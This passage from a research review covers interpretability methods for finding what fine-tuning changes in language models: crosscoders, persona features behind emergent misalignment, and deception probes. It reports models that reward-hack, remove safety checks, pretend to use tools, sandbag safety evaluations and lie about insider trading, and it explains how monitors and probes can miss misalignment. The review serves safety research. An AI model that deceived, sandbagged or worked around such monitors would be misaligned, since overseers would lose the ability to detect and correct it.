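In the toy example, the old feature would have the direction (1, 0) in both models, so r = 0.5. A new feature could have the direction (0, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the fine-tuned one, so r = 1. With strengths of 1 and 0.8, these two features reconstruct both activations perfectly.

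The crosscoder could miss the new feature if the new component always accompanied the old one in the same proportion. A single feature with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.8) would then reconstruct both activations just as well. Its r would be 0.56, so it would look shared even though its direction had turned by 39°. Comparing the directions as well as their lengths would reveal this change.

The opposite mistake, in which a shared feature looks new, was common. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traced it to the L1 penalty that researchers had used to train crosscoders. This penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the sum of its two decoder norms and causes errors in two ways.

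**Shrinkage.** Suppose a concept contributes 0.25 to the chat model's activation and 0.1 to the base model's. Fix the feature's strength at 1 and let λ = 0.2. If the feature's base direction has length b, its part of the loss is

(0.1 − b)² + 0.2b

This is smallest when b = 0, so training removes the base direction. By the same calculation, training shortens the chat direction only from 0.25 to 0.15. The crosscoder's r is therefore 1, which makes the concept look new, although the base model has it at 40% of the chat model's strength.

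**Splitting.** Suppose instead that a concept has a strength of 1 in both models. The crosscoder could represent it with one shared feature, whose two directions of length 1 give a penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. It could also use two separate features, one for the base model only and one for the chat model only. These reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same total penalty, so training does not favor the shared feature. If the crosscoder learns the separate features, fine-tuning will appear to have removed one feature and added another.

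Minder and colleagues developed a check for both errors. For a feature that looks new, they find the multiple of its chat direction that best fits each model's activations. Fitting it to the crosscoder's reconstruction errors reveals shrunken directions, and fitting it to the reconstructions reveals split ones. In the shrinkage example, the base model's multiple would be 40% of the chat model's, so the concept isn't new.

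Minder and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the highest-scoring features across a batch of tokens. A feature's score is its activation times the sum of its two decoder norms. Because the loss no longer penalizes these norms, training has no reason to shrink the base model's norm from 0.1 to 0. BatchTopK also discourages splitting, because two features would take up two of the limited places when one would do. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, both problems were severe in the standard crosscoder. The BatchTopK version mostly avoided them and found more features that were genuinely specific to the chat model, including several related to refusal.

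A feature truly exclusive to one model can still be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues noticed that such features tend to be active on many tokens and respond to several unrelated things. Their toy-model experiments suggest that this happens because features compete for places in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so it is usually a better use of a place, and the few exclusive features each have to cover several concepts.

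This may help explain why a crosscoder did worse than stage-wise diffing on the sleeper agents. The crosscoder found the relevant features but didn't separate them from many unrelated differences between the models. Bricken and colleagues made that comparison before the improved training method existed, so it doesn't show how a BatchTopK crosscoder would perform.

### Narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces

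The changes made by fine-tuning can be much easier to detect if the training data was narrow. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a model on random text before and after fine-tuning, subtracted the old activations from the new ones on the first few tokens, and averaged the differences. They used neither an SAE nor a crosscoder.

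In the toy example, suppose fine-tuning adds (0, 0.8) to the activation on every token. Activations vary from text to text, but subtracting the original activation from the fine-tuned one always gives (0, 0.8), so the average difference is also (0, 0.8). This makes the new component that the dictionary missed easy to find.

The researchers interpreted the average difference by looking at which tokens it promoted and by adding it to the model's activations to steer its output. The steered model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data in format and general content, even though the difference was computed on random text unrelated to that data. An AI agent given these results was much better at working out what the fine-tuning had been about than agents that could only question the model.

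The traces appeared in several kinds of model organism, including models with emergent misalignment and models trained to believe false facts or to keep a word secret. The models had from 1 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace left by fine-tuning comes from overfitting. If every training example contains bad medical advice, a constant push towards that subject lowers the loss on all of them, and there are no examples on other subjects where the push would raise the loss. Adding ordinary pretraining text to the fine-tuning data should provide such examples, and when they tried this, most of the trace disappeared.

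This makes many model organisms easier to investigate than real cases. A company's usual fine-tuning covers a wide range of tasks, so a flaw that arises from it may not leave a constant trace of any one subject. An interpretability tool that correctly identifies what is wrong with a narrowly trained organism may have detected only the subject of the training data, not how the misbehaviour works. Researchers can guard against this by mixing ordinary text into the organism's training data. They can also check whether the average difference on random text is enough to identify the flaw. If it is, a more complicated tool's success on that organism isn't very impressive.

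The traces are useful in themselves for some audits. Someone who has both a suspicious version of an open-weight model and the original could run this comparison first, because it takes very little computation and requires no knowledge of the fine-tuning data.

### Comparing individual neurons

Researchers can also compare neurons without a dictionary. A neuron keeps its place in the network when the model is fine-tuned, so they can compare it directly with its earlier version. They have mostly avoided this because many neurons each respond to several unrelated things.

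Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic think this objection is overstated. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), they looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in a Llama chat model adds the token "John" in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also in text about who wrote the Gospel of John. If one looks only at what activates this neuron, it seems incoherent. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

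An MLP neuron's output is its activation times a vector that is the same for every input, so fine-tuning can change when the neuron is active or change the vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons before and after fine-tuning in model organisms with backdoors, emergent misalignment, and traits acquired through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They identified neurons behind the trained behaviours and developed methods for finding those behaviours from the weights. These methods helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden.

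They also concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This agrees with Galichin and colleagues' account of feature drift, and it comes from a method that doesn't depend on how well an SAE reconstructs activations. The auditing results call for more caution, because emergent misalignment and subliminal learning were among the cases where narrow fine-tuning left obvious traces on random text.

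Shone and Dunlap applied the same comparison to public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge through backdoor-like mechanisms instead of removing it.

Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using descriptions of what activated them and what they added to the residual stream. The chosen neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did better at steering, where they worked about as well as trained methods.

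## Persona features in emergently misaligned models

Emergent misalignment is puzzling because the training seems to have little in common with its effects. For example, a model trained to give bad advice about cars may also recommend bank robbery. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI released a study that used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find out what such training had changed inside GPT-4o. It is the best-known case of researchers using an SAE to find a possible explanation that they could then test by steering.

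### Many kinds of bad data

Wang and colleagues first checked that the effect also occurred outside code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong answer might tell people never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and were harder to spot.

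The researchers then gave each fine-tuned model 44 prompts, such as asking what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o grade the responses. A response counted as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers used for fine-tuning made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. Fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training gave similar results.

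Reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini also caused emergent misalignment. For questions about code, health, law and car maintenance, the researchers used one grader that rewarded inaccurate answers and another that rewarded accurate ones. The models rewarded for inaccuracy became misaligned, especially those that started from a version without safety training. They also became less coherent during training, so the researchers studied the latest saved copy with less than 5% incoherent answers.

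The reinforcement learning result suggests that training may strengthen something the model already has. In fine-tuning, the model copies thousands of complete answers from a model that was told to be wrong, and those answers might carry traces of a malicious attitude. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a score for each answer it writes, which provides much less information, but it can still become broadly misaligned. Some models trained this way described themselves in their chains of thought as "AntiGPT", an "edgy persona", or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character from a well-known jailbreak.

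### From 2.1 million features to ten

OpenAI trained the SAE on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. It had 2.1 million features, 64 of them active on each token. Wang and colleagues narrowed these down in four steps:

1. They ran the original GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions on the 44 prompts, averaged each feature's strength over the tokens, and ranked the features by how much they had risen. The top 1,000 became candidates.
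2. They added each candidate's direction to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength and graded the answers.
3. For the most promising candidates, they looked for the strength that caused the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. They kept the ten strongest features.
4. They subtracted each of the ten from the misaligned models, which reduced misalignment.

Each feature is numbered by its rank in the first step. The feature with the strongest steering effect was #10, and another of the final ten was #573. None of features #1 to #9, which rose the most, made the final ten, so a researcher who read only their labels would have missed all ten.

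The same 44 prompts served both to find the features and to measure their effects, which could favour features that happen to suit those prompts. But any one of the misaligned models was enough to identify the most relevant features, so finding them doesn't depend on averaging over nine models.

### The proposed mechanism

In pretraining text, feature #10 is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chat data, it is strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Adding it to GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil villain, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm in a broad sense. For example, #89 is active on long passages of sarcastically bad advice, #31 on satire in reported speech, and #249 on understatement.

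Adding feature #10 made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while adding #31 caused factual errors. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate #31 and #55 (sarcasm in fiction), and subtly wrong advice tended to activate #249. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model, so the toxic persona is only part of the explanation.

The researchers propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, because it has to predict text by all sorts of people. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, since that makes the training answers more likely. Those characters also do other bad things, so the fine-tuned model misbehaves in other ways too.

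A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model answers as a careful adviser 99% of the time and as a villain 1% of the time. The adviser gives bad health advice in 1% of answers, and the villain gives it in 90%. The overall chance of bad advice is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.90, or about 1.9%. If training raises the villain's share to 50%, the chance rises to about 46% without the model learning anything new about health. The villain would also answer half of the questions on other topics, such as money.

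*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) calls this type of explanation the inference account, because the model treats bad answers as evidence about who is speaking. In the toy model, a single bad answer should raise the probability of the villain from 1% to 48%. The alternative, the accumulation account, is that training pushes the model in whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions also happen to affect other behaviour.

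*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the inference account with behavioural evidence. Training models to have an explicit character made them more misaligned, and across more situations, than training them on incorrect answers did. The paper notes that its evidence from inside the models is only correlational.

### Early warnings

Wang and colleagues also tested whether feature #10 could reveal a problem before ordinary tests did. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data, either insecure code or subtly wrong health advice. At 5% bad data (300 examples), the feature was substantially more active in both cases, but the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and, in a mild form, at 75% for code.

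It is less clear what the feature detected when 5% of the data was bad. It may have been an early stage of broad misalignment, or the bad examples themselves, which the model was learning to imitate. Both would make the feature's activation rise as the share of bad data grew. Either is a reason to inspect the training set, but the difference matters when deciding whether to call the 5% model misaligned.

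The researchers got better evidence by training GPT-4o to reward-hack. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests, such as skipping a test or writing in the expected answer. The model scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but feature #10 was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions, though less active than in the models trained on bad advice. Despite its 0% score, the model was more likely to pretend it had used tools it didn't have, to remove safety checks that got in the way of another goal, and to invent facts about events after its training data ended.

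Feature #10 correctly flagged a model that had passed the main test, but it didn't show what was wrong with the model. Adding the feature to GPT-4o didn't increase pretended tool use. When the researchers repeated their search with prompts for the new problems, they found a deception feature that did increase it. They also found a feature for descriptions of crimes, which had the largest effect on removing safety checks.

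Feature #10 can also be nearly inactive when a model misbehaves. After only 5–10 steps of fine-tuning on human-written data, GPT-4o became somewhat incoherent and gave some misaligned answers, even when the data was harmless. One model suggested putting up a "no trespassing" sign to keep a neighbour off the lawn and, if that failed, urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance. Feature #10 was barely active in these models. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, in which garbled answers sometimes happen to be offensive. They are probably right, but a monitor that relied on feature #10 would still fail to detect these answers.

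### Features that fall

The original search mainly considered features whose activation rose after fine-tuning. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers added each one back to the misaligned models and found that several restored good behaviour. Many of these respond to advice, explanations or the answers in question-and-answer text.

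The feature that fell most, #−1, was also the best at restoring good behaviour. Adding it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model, whereas adding any of the other restoring features made the models less coherent. In web text, it responds to instructional writing. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is also the most active feature. It is slightly active on the word "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on "you" in users' messages. OpenAI called it the "assistant persona" feature.

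In steering experiments, adding the toxic persona feature to a normal model causes misalignment, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduces misalignment. Adding many of the restoring features to a misaligned model also reduces misalignment, but subtracting them from a normal model does little harm. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned persona features as driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it.

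A simple competition between features could produce this pattern. Suppose a model gives a malicious answer only if its villain feature is stronger than its assistant feature, and neither strength can go below zero. The normal model has a villain strength of 0 and an assistant strength of 3. Fine-tuning changes these to 2 and 1, so the model answers maliciously. Restoring the assistant feature to 3 stops the malicious answers. But removing the assistant feature from the normal model leaves both strengths at 0, and the model still won't answer maliciously unless its villain feature is raised.

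Style may explain part of the result for #−1, as it may for the "provocative" feature, because adding #−1 makes answers clear, neutral and practical. The low incoherence score shows only that the answers stayed coherent under steering. The separate evidence that the feature's activation falls during fine-tuning doesn't have this problem.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies a direction for a model's default character and suggests using it to monitor whether a deployed model drifts from that character. Such a monitor would detect the loss of normal behaviour, so it wouldn't need a feature for each type of harmful persona.

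### Replications in open models

OpenAI's results depend on a private model and a very large private SAE. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, partly reproduced them on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using SAEs with about 131,000 features. They fine-tuned the chat versions of both models on bad medical advice and looked for the features most aligned with the average change in activations, measured just before the model began its answer.

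One persona feature in Llama responded to DAN jailbreaks that asked the model to be evil, and adding it made the model write a fantasy about causing a nuclear meltdown. Another responded to requests for nonsense. Adding that feature made the model output advice to make money quickly by folding a paper clip 17 times and opening a rift to an ice cream parlour. Qwen had features for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains such as Sauron.

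Removing ten such features from a single layer significantly reduced misalignment in each model, but didn't eliminate it. To Arditi and Chen's surprise, Llama's ten features also rose after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. A rise in a "villain" feature is therefore weak evidence of misalignment unless researchers compare it with the rise after similar harmless training.

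In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on good and bad versions of medical, legal and security data. They ranked features by the difference between the model trained on good data and the one trained on bad data. This should cancel out features that rose because of the subject alone, since those should rise in both. From the top 200 for each subject, they chose about 30 candidates per model whose labels seemed relevant.

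About a fifth of the candidate features could make a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest was a "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Adding it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning on bad data had produced at most 35%. As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 random features each from the same top-200 lists. The random features averaged 0.2% misalignment or less at their most effective strength, compared with 2–5% for the chosen ones. This is good evidence that the labels helped in choosing features, even though most of the chosen features did not make the model misaligned.

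The assistant features replicated too. Adding a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment in the medical version of Llama from 23% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%.

In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that most effectively caused misalignment did not fix the misaligned models across subjects, so fine-tuning had apparently relied on other features.

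### Where the characters come from

If a model learns these characters in pretraining, some of its pretraining text should resemble them. The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used a sample of one million web pages from an open collection. For each of 23 features that could cause misalignment, they found the pages with the highest average activation.

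Some features activated on pages about dark fictional characters, and others on accounts of coercion or of violence justified as self-defence. Features for sarcasm activated on mocking pages about all kinds of subjects. Many of the pages were opinionated blog posts or character descriptions on fan sites.

The researchers then tried to cause emergent misalignment by training on this material. When they fine-tuned each model on one feature's top 1,000 pages, 21 of the 23 features became more active, but the models mostly started writing like web pages. For three of the features, the researchers also turned pages into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the human wording. The most misaligned model trained on these pairs showed 4.6% misalignment and was incoherent 32% of the time.

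Finally, Vetter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on these pairs did cause misalignment, in up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers, with incoherence under 10%. Pairs inspired by random pages caused misalignment in 4.0% of answers under the same training settings, so the content of the pages and the form in which the model saw it both mattered. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. That would also fit OpenAI's finding that human-written data failed to activate feature #10.

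This still doesn't show that the villain pages created the villain features. A page can activate a feature without helping to form it, and nobody knows whether these pages were in the models' training data. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to repeat the pretraining with such pages added or removed.

The evidence about when the directions form is better. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. At each checkpoint, the researchers computed a direction for evil by comparing activations on text the model wrote about a harmful character with activations on text about a harmless one. They could first do this after 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from early in pretraining could make the finished chat model more evil, although the earliest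 ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions.

The model therefore has an evil direction before fine-tuning. Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning needs such directions. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, differences in the activations reflected the description of the speaker. He built a small set of directions from these differences before doing any harmful fine-tuning.

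Removing the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misalignment. The directions overlapped considerably with a known direction for the assistant, but removing only the part that didn't overlap still cut misalignment to 0%. In this model at least, preventing misalignment didn't depend on interfering with the assistant direction.

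These are the most direct tests of the inference account, but the prevention result is weak evidence because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its score for doing so fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf may have stopped the model from generalizing the bad advice into broader misalignment, or from learning to give it at all. When he removed the directions from a model that was already misaligned, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared, so the directions seem to matter more for learning the behaviour than for displaying it.

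### Explanations without a dictionary

Nadaf and several other groups found directions for emergent misalignment without using an SAE. Wang and colleagues describe work in which Soligo and colleagues took a misaligned model's average activation on misaligned answers and subtracted its average on aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models improved their alignment. Soligo and colleagues also used this method to find directions for particular kinds of misalignment.

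Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used the same kind of direction to look for the parts of the model responsible for misalignment. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they found the five attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that pushed activations most strongly along the misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in all three copies.

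Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's five heads with the original model's output. Misalignment fell from 39% to 23% in the medical copy, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine prompts, and they warn that their direction may partly reflect the content or style of the answers. But if the five heads were irrelevant to misalignment, replacing them would probably have had as little effect as replacing random ones.

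The misbehaviour probably depends on more than one direction, though a few seem to account for most of it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that the effect of a harmful steering vector on Qwen3.5-27B grew as the researchers kept more of its dimensions. Wang and colleagues' features also had different effects, with some leading to crimes in the model's answers and others to errors. Averaging misaligned answers blends these directions together.

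Subtracting averages takes far less compute than training an SAE with 2.1 million features, but the SAE separated the change into named parts. Wang and colleagues say it immediately gave them hypotheses to test and got them further, faster, than simpler methods. This is plausible because they couldn't have learned from an average difference that subtly wrong advice activates features for understatement while obviously wrong advice activates features for sarcasm. However, they are reporting their own experience and didn't run a controlled comparison.

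Minegishi and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Vetter and colleagues, do use SAE features but explain emergent misalignment by the geometry of superposition. Because features overlap, strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. In the earlier toy model, if fine-tuning added 5 times the formal-tone direction, the reading for lying would rise by 3, even if no training example contained a lie. On this account, fine-tuning data is dangerous when the features it strengthens lie close to toxic ones.

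This is a version of the accumulation account, in which the villain feature rises as a side effect. In OpenAI's account, it rises because it helps the model predict bad answers. The two accounts are hard to separate because concepts that occur together may also have similar directions. One test is whether a model can learn the narrow task just as well without the villain features, which would show that it didn't need them to learn the task.

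Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, ran something close to this test. They found 20 SAE features that controlled misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B, then penalised the model during fine-tuning whenever one of them moved in the harmful direction. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

ReLU(z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's strength in the model being trained and z₀ is its strength in the original. If the original strength is 0.5, a rise to 2 adds a penalty of 2.25, while a fall to 0.3 adds nothing.

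This reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects. The models still learned to give bad advice in their training subject, only about 4% less reliably. Features found using financial advice also worked for health, law and the other subjects. Penalising random features didn't prevent misalignment. The researchers also measured misalignment on different prompts from those used to find the features, which removes one of the doubts about OpenAI's search.

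Ustaomeroglu and Qu's BLOCK-EM result seems to conflict with Nadaf's, in which the narrow behaviour vanished along with the broad misalignment. The difference may come from the methods. Nadaf removed whole directions from the activations, and his score for narrow behaviour came from the same alignment ratings as his main result, so anything that raised alignment generally would lower that score. The BLOCK-EM result is therefore better evidence. It suggests that strengthening a villain persona is an easy way for a model to learn to give bad advice, but that the model can learn it in other ways if training penalizes that one.

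### An unusually convenient case

Wang and colleagues describe their investigation as relatively straightforward. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it easily and had a grader that recognised it. They also compared the model before and after brief training on narrow data, so the misaligned features were likely to be among the most obvious changes.

The researchers tested how much the first advantage mattered by ranking features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 misalignment prompts. Feature #10 and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. Someone reading all 100 labels might have noticed them, but the researchers would still have needed to know what behaviour to measure to find out which features affected it. OpenAI's later attribution method does not need a second model, but it still requires examples of the bad answers.

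Narrow training data is a bigger concern because it leaves traces that simpler methods can detect even on random text. The persona features are more informative than those traces in one respect. A trace of bad medical advice reveals the subject of the training, whereas feature #10 rose after training on many different subjects and could cause misbehaviour in a model that had received none of that training. But the feature might not stand out as clearly after months of training on thousands of tasks.

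Emergent misalignment may be less stable than early results suggested. OpenAI found that 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code almost completely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, and that correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports very fast recovery at first, but this result depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data. After the researchers evened these out while preserving the meaning, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. The paper suggests that some of the reported behaviour may come from quirks of the data and the tests.

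Nadaf also did not reproduce the original control result. His models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, while those trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. If the model were inferring a malicious speaker, the educational version should have been safer. These rates are low, and at the first step of training, insecure code did push the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than the educational version did. But the inference account has stronger support from experiments with bad advice than from those with insecure code, which made the phenomenon famous.

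OpenAI's most important advantage may have been brief training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's 93% reduction came from one pass through the training data. When they trained for more passes with the same penalty, misalignment gradually returned. It returned even when they froze every layer after the penalised one, so its return didn't depend on changes to later layers. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's during generation removed the misalignment again.

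The misalignment was therefore passing through the same layer in some other form. A new search of that layer found different features that could steer the misalignment, and penalising the old and new features together kept it lower. The researchers doubt that the old features had changed meaning, because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. This is weak evidence, since features can change meaning even when reconstruction stays good. Either way, someone monitoring only the original 20 features would have seen them stay suppressed while the model became misaligned again.

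## What deception probes detect

Researchers train deception probes on activations labelled "honest" or "deceptive". What a probe detects depends on what those labels mean, and their meaning differs considerably between studies.

### Falsehoods, lies and deception

A lie is usually defined as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model that names the wrong winner of an election held after its training data ended is therefore mistaken rather than lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give the example of a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the words as a reflex.

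Researchers can't rely on a lying model to report its beliefs, so they usually take its belief to be whatever it consistently says when it is under no pressure to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Deception in this sense doesn't require a false statement. A seller who praises a car's new engine and keeps quiet about its failing brakes can deceive a buyer without lying. An actor, however, says false things without trying to fool anyone, and a model playing a liar in a story may be doing the same.

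| What the model does | Is the statement false? | Does the model believe it is false? | Does the model intend to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong winner of a recent election | Yes | No | No |
| Says the Earth is flat while playing a flat-earther | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Praises a car's engine to hide its failing brakes | No | No | Yes |
| In a test scenario, denies having inside information about a trade | Yes | Probably | Disputed |

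Some probes use labels for whether a simple statement is true, such as whether a city is in a certain country. Models represent most of these facts correctly, so the labels can't separate statements that are false from statements the model represents as false. Others use labels for which instruction the model received, or for whether its answer under pressure contradicts its answer to a neutral version of the question. None of these labels directly records an intention to mislead.

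### Apollo Research's probes

Much of the later work responds to *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). In that paper, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used two training sets to build probes for Llama-3.3-70B.

The first consists of pairs of instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. After both instructions, the researchers inserted the same statement of fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", as the model's answer. They ignored the last five tokens, so the probe trained only on words before the fact was complete. The model never tells a lie of its own, and the label records only which instruction it received.

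The second training set consists of answers to short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth.

The tests were more realistic. In one, the model acts as a trading bot, receives an inside tip and can trade on it against company policy. Its manager then asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the tests. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, it caught 95–99% of deceptive answers.

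Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this too weak for a robust defence. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary of the study, describes several failures. The probe gave high scores to honest confessions of earlier deception, and to some other honest answers for no apparent reason. Sometimes its scores for individual tokens looked reasonable but their average was wrong. It also gave much lower scores to text unrelated to deception, so it may partly have been detecting the topic of deception.

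GPT-4o detected deception about as well as the best probes by reading the transcripts, even though the team had put more effort into the probes. The lies in these tests must have been fairly visible in the text. Apollo's researchers said they were especially curious about cases where the transcript doesn't reveal the deception, where a probe would be most valuable.

The reported recall was also partly due to an apparent mistake in the published code. Cooney and colleagues found that the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens from harmless answers, although the probe's final score is an average over each answer. Pooling tokens gives long answers more weight, so if short harmless answers tend to score higher, the threshold will be too low. When Cooney and colleagues used whole-answer scores instead, recall on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake doesn't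 affect the AUROC.

### Detecting the prompt instead of the lie

A probe trained on instruction pairs could succeed by recognising the effect of the instruction, regardless of what the model then says. Some tests can't reveal this problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in one such test, AI Liar, the honest and deceptive examples contain identical answers and differ only in the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of the conversation.

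Four of that study's five probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on AI Liar. On Apollo's role-play test, where the content of the answer determines whether it is deceptive, the best of them scored 0.706. Apollo's probe scored 0.964 on the same test using Llama-3.3-70B, so model size may also have mattered.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated the prompt from the answer. They had three models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. They asked each character about 100 questions, then asked the same questions with an ordinary assistant prompt. For example, the assistant said the 1969 Moon landing was real, while a conspiracy theorist said the government had filmed it in Hollywood. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the assistant's belief,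 even if it agreed with the character's.

Most of the earlier probes they tested on Llama-3.3-70B had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the false answers followed character prompts and all the true ones followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt, with these results:

- Apollo's instruction-pair probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse than chance.
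- Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe, which uses activations from the model's answer to that follow-up question, fell from 0.901 to 0.328.
- A probe trained on true and false answers to identical prompts barely changed, going from 0.906 to 0.901.

A shared character prompt tells the model to play someone who would not give the true answer, so the true answer also disobeys the prompt. To test obedience separately, von Klinski and colleagues asked for sums in a particular format. If the model must use square brackets, "(13)" is the right answer to 7 + 6 in the wrong format, and "[11]" is the wrong answer in the right format. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answers as more truthful, and Apollo's instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of only 0.170. The exception had done poorly on the original character test, scoring only 0.196.

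The probes had apparently learned to classify disobedience as dishonesty. A probe can easily confuse the two because developers train models both to follow instructions and to tell the truth, and a dishonest answer usually breaks one of the rules the model has learned.

To separate the two, von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts and added questions where the system prompt required a wrong answer. It scored 0.976 with the shared character prompt and at least 0.900 on all three models. It also scored perfectly on the formatting test, but this is less impressive because the researchers designed its training data to remove that correlation.

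There may be other correlations that nobody has thought to remove. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for surface cues, but only 0.171 with the shared character prompt.

The new probe detects statements that the ordinary assistant treats as false. It would presumably flag false claims in a novel's dialogue as well as in a fraudulent email, so it may not suit someone looking for deception.

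### Evidence in the text

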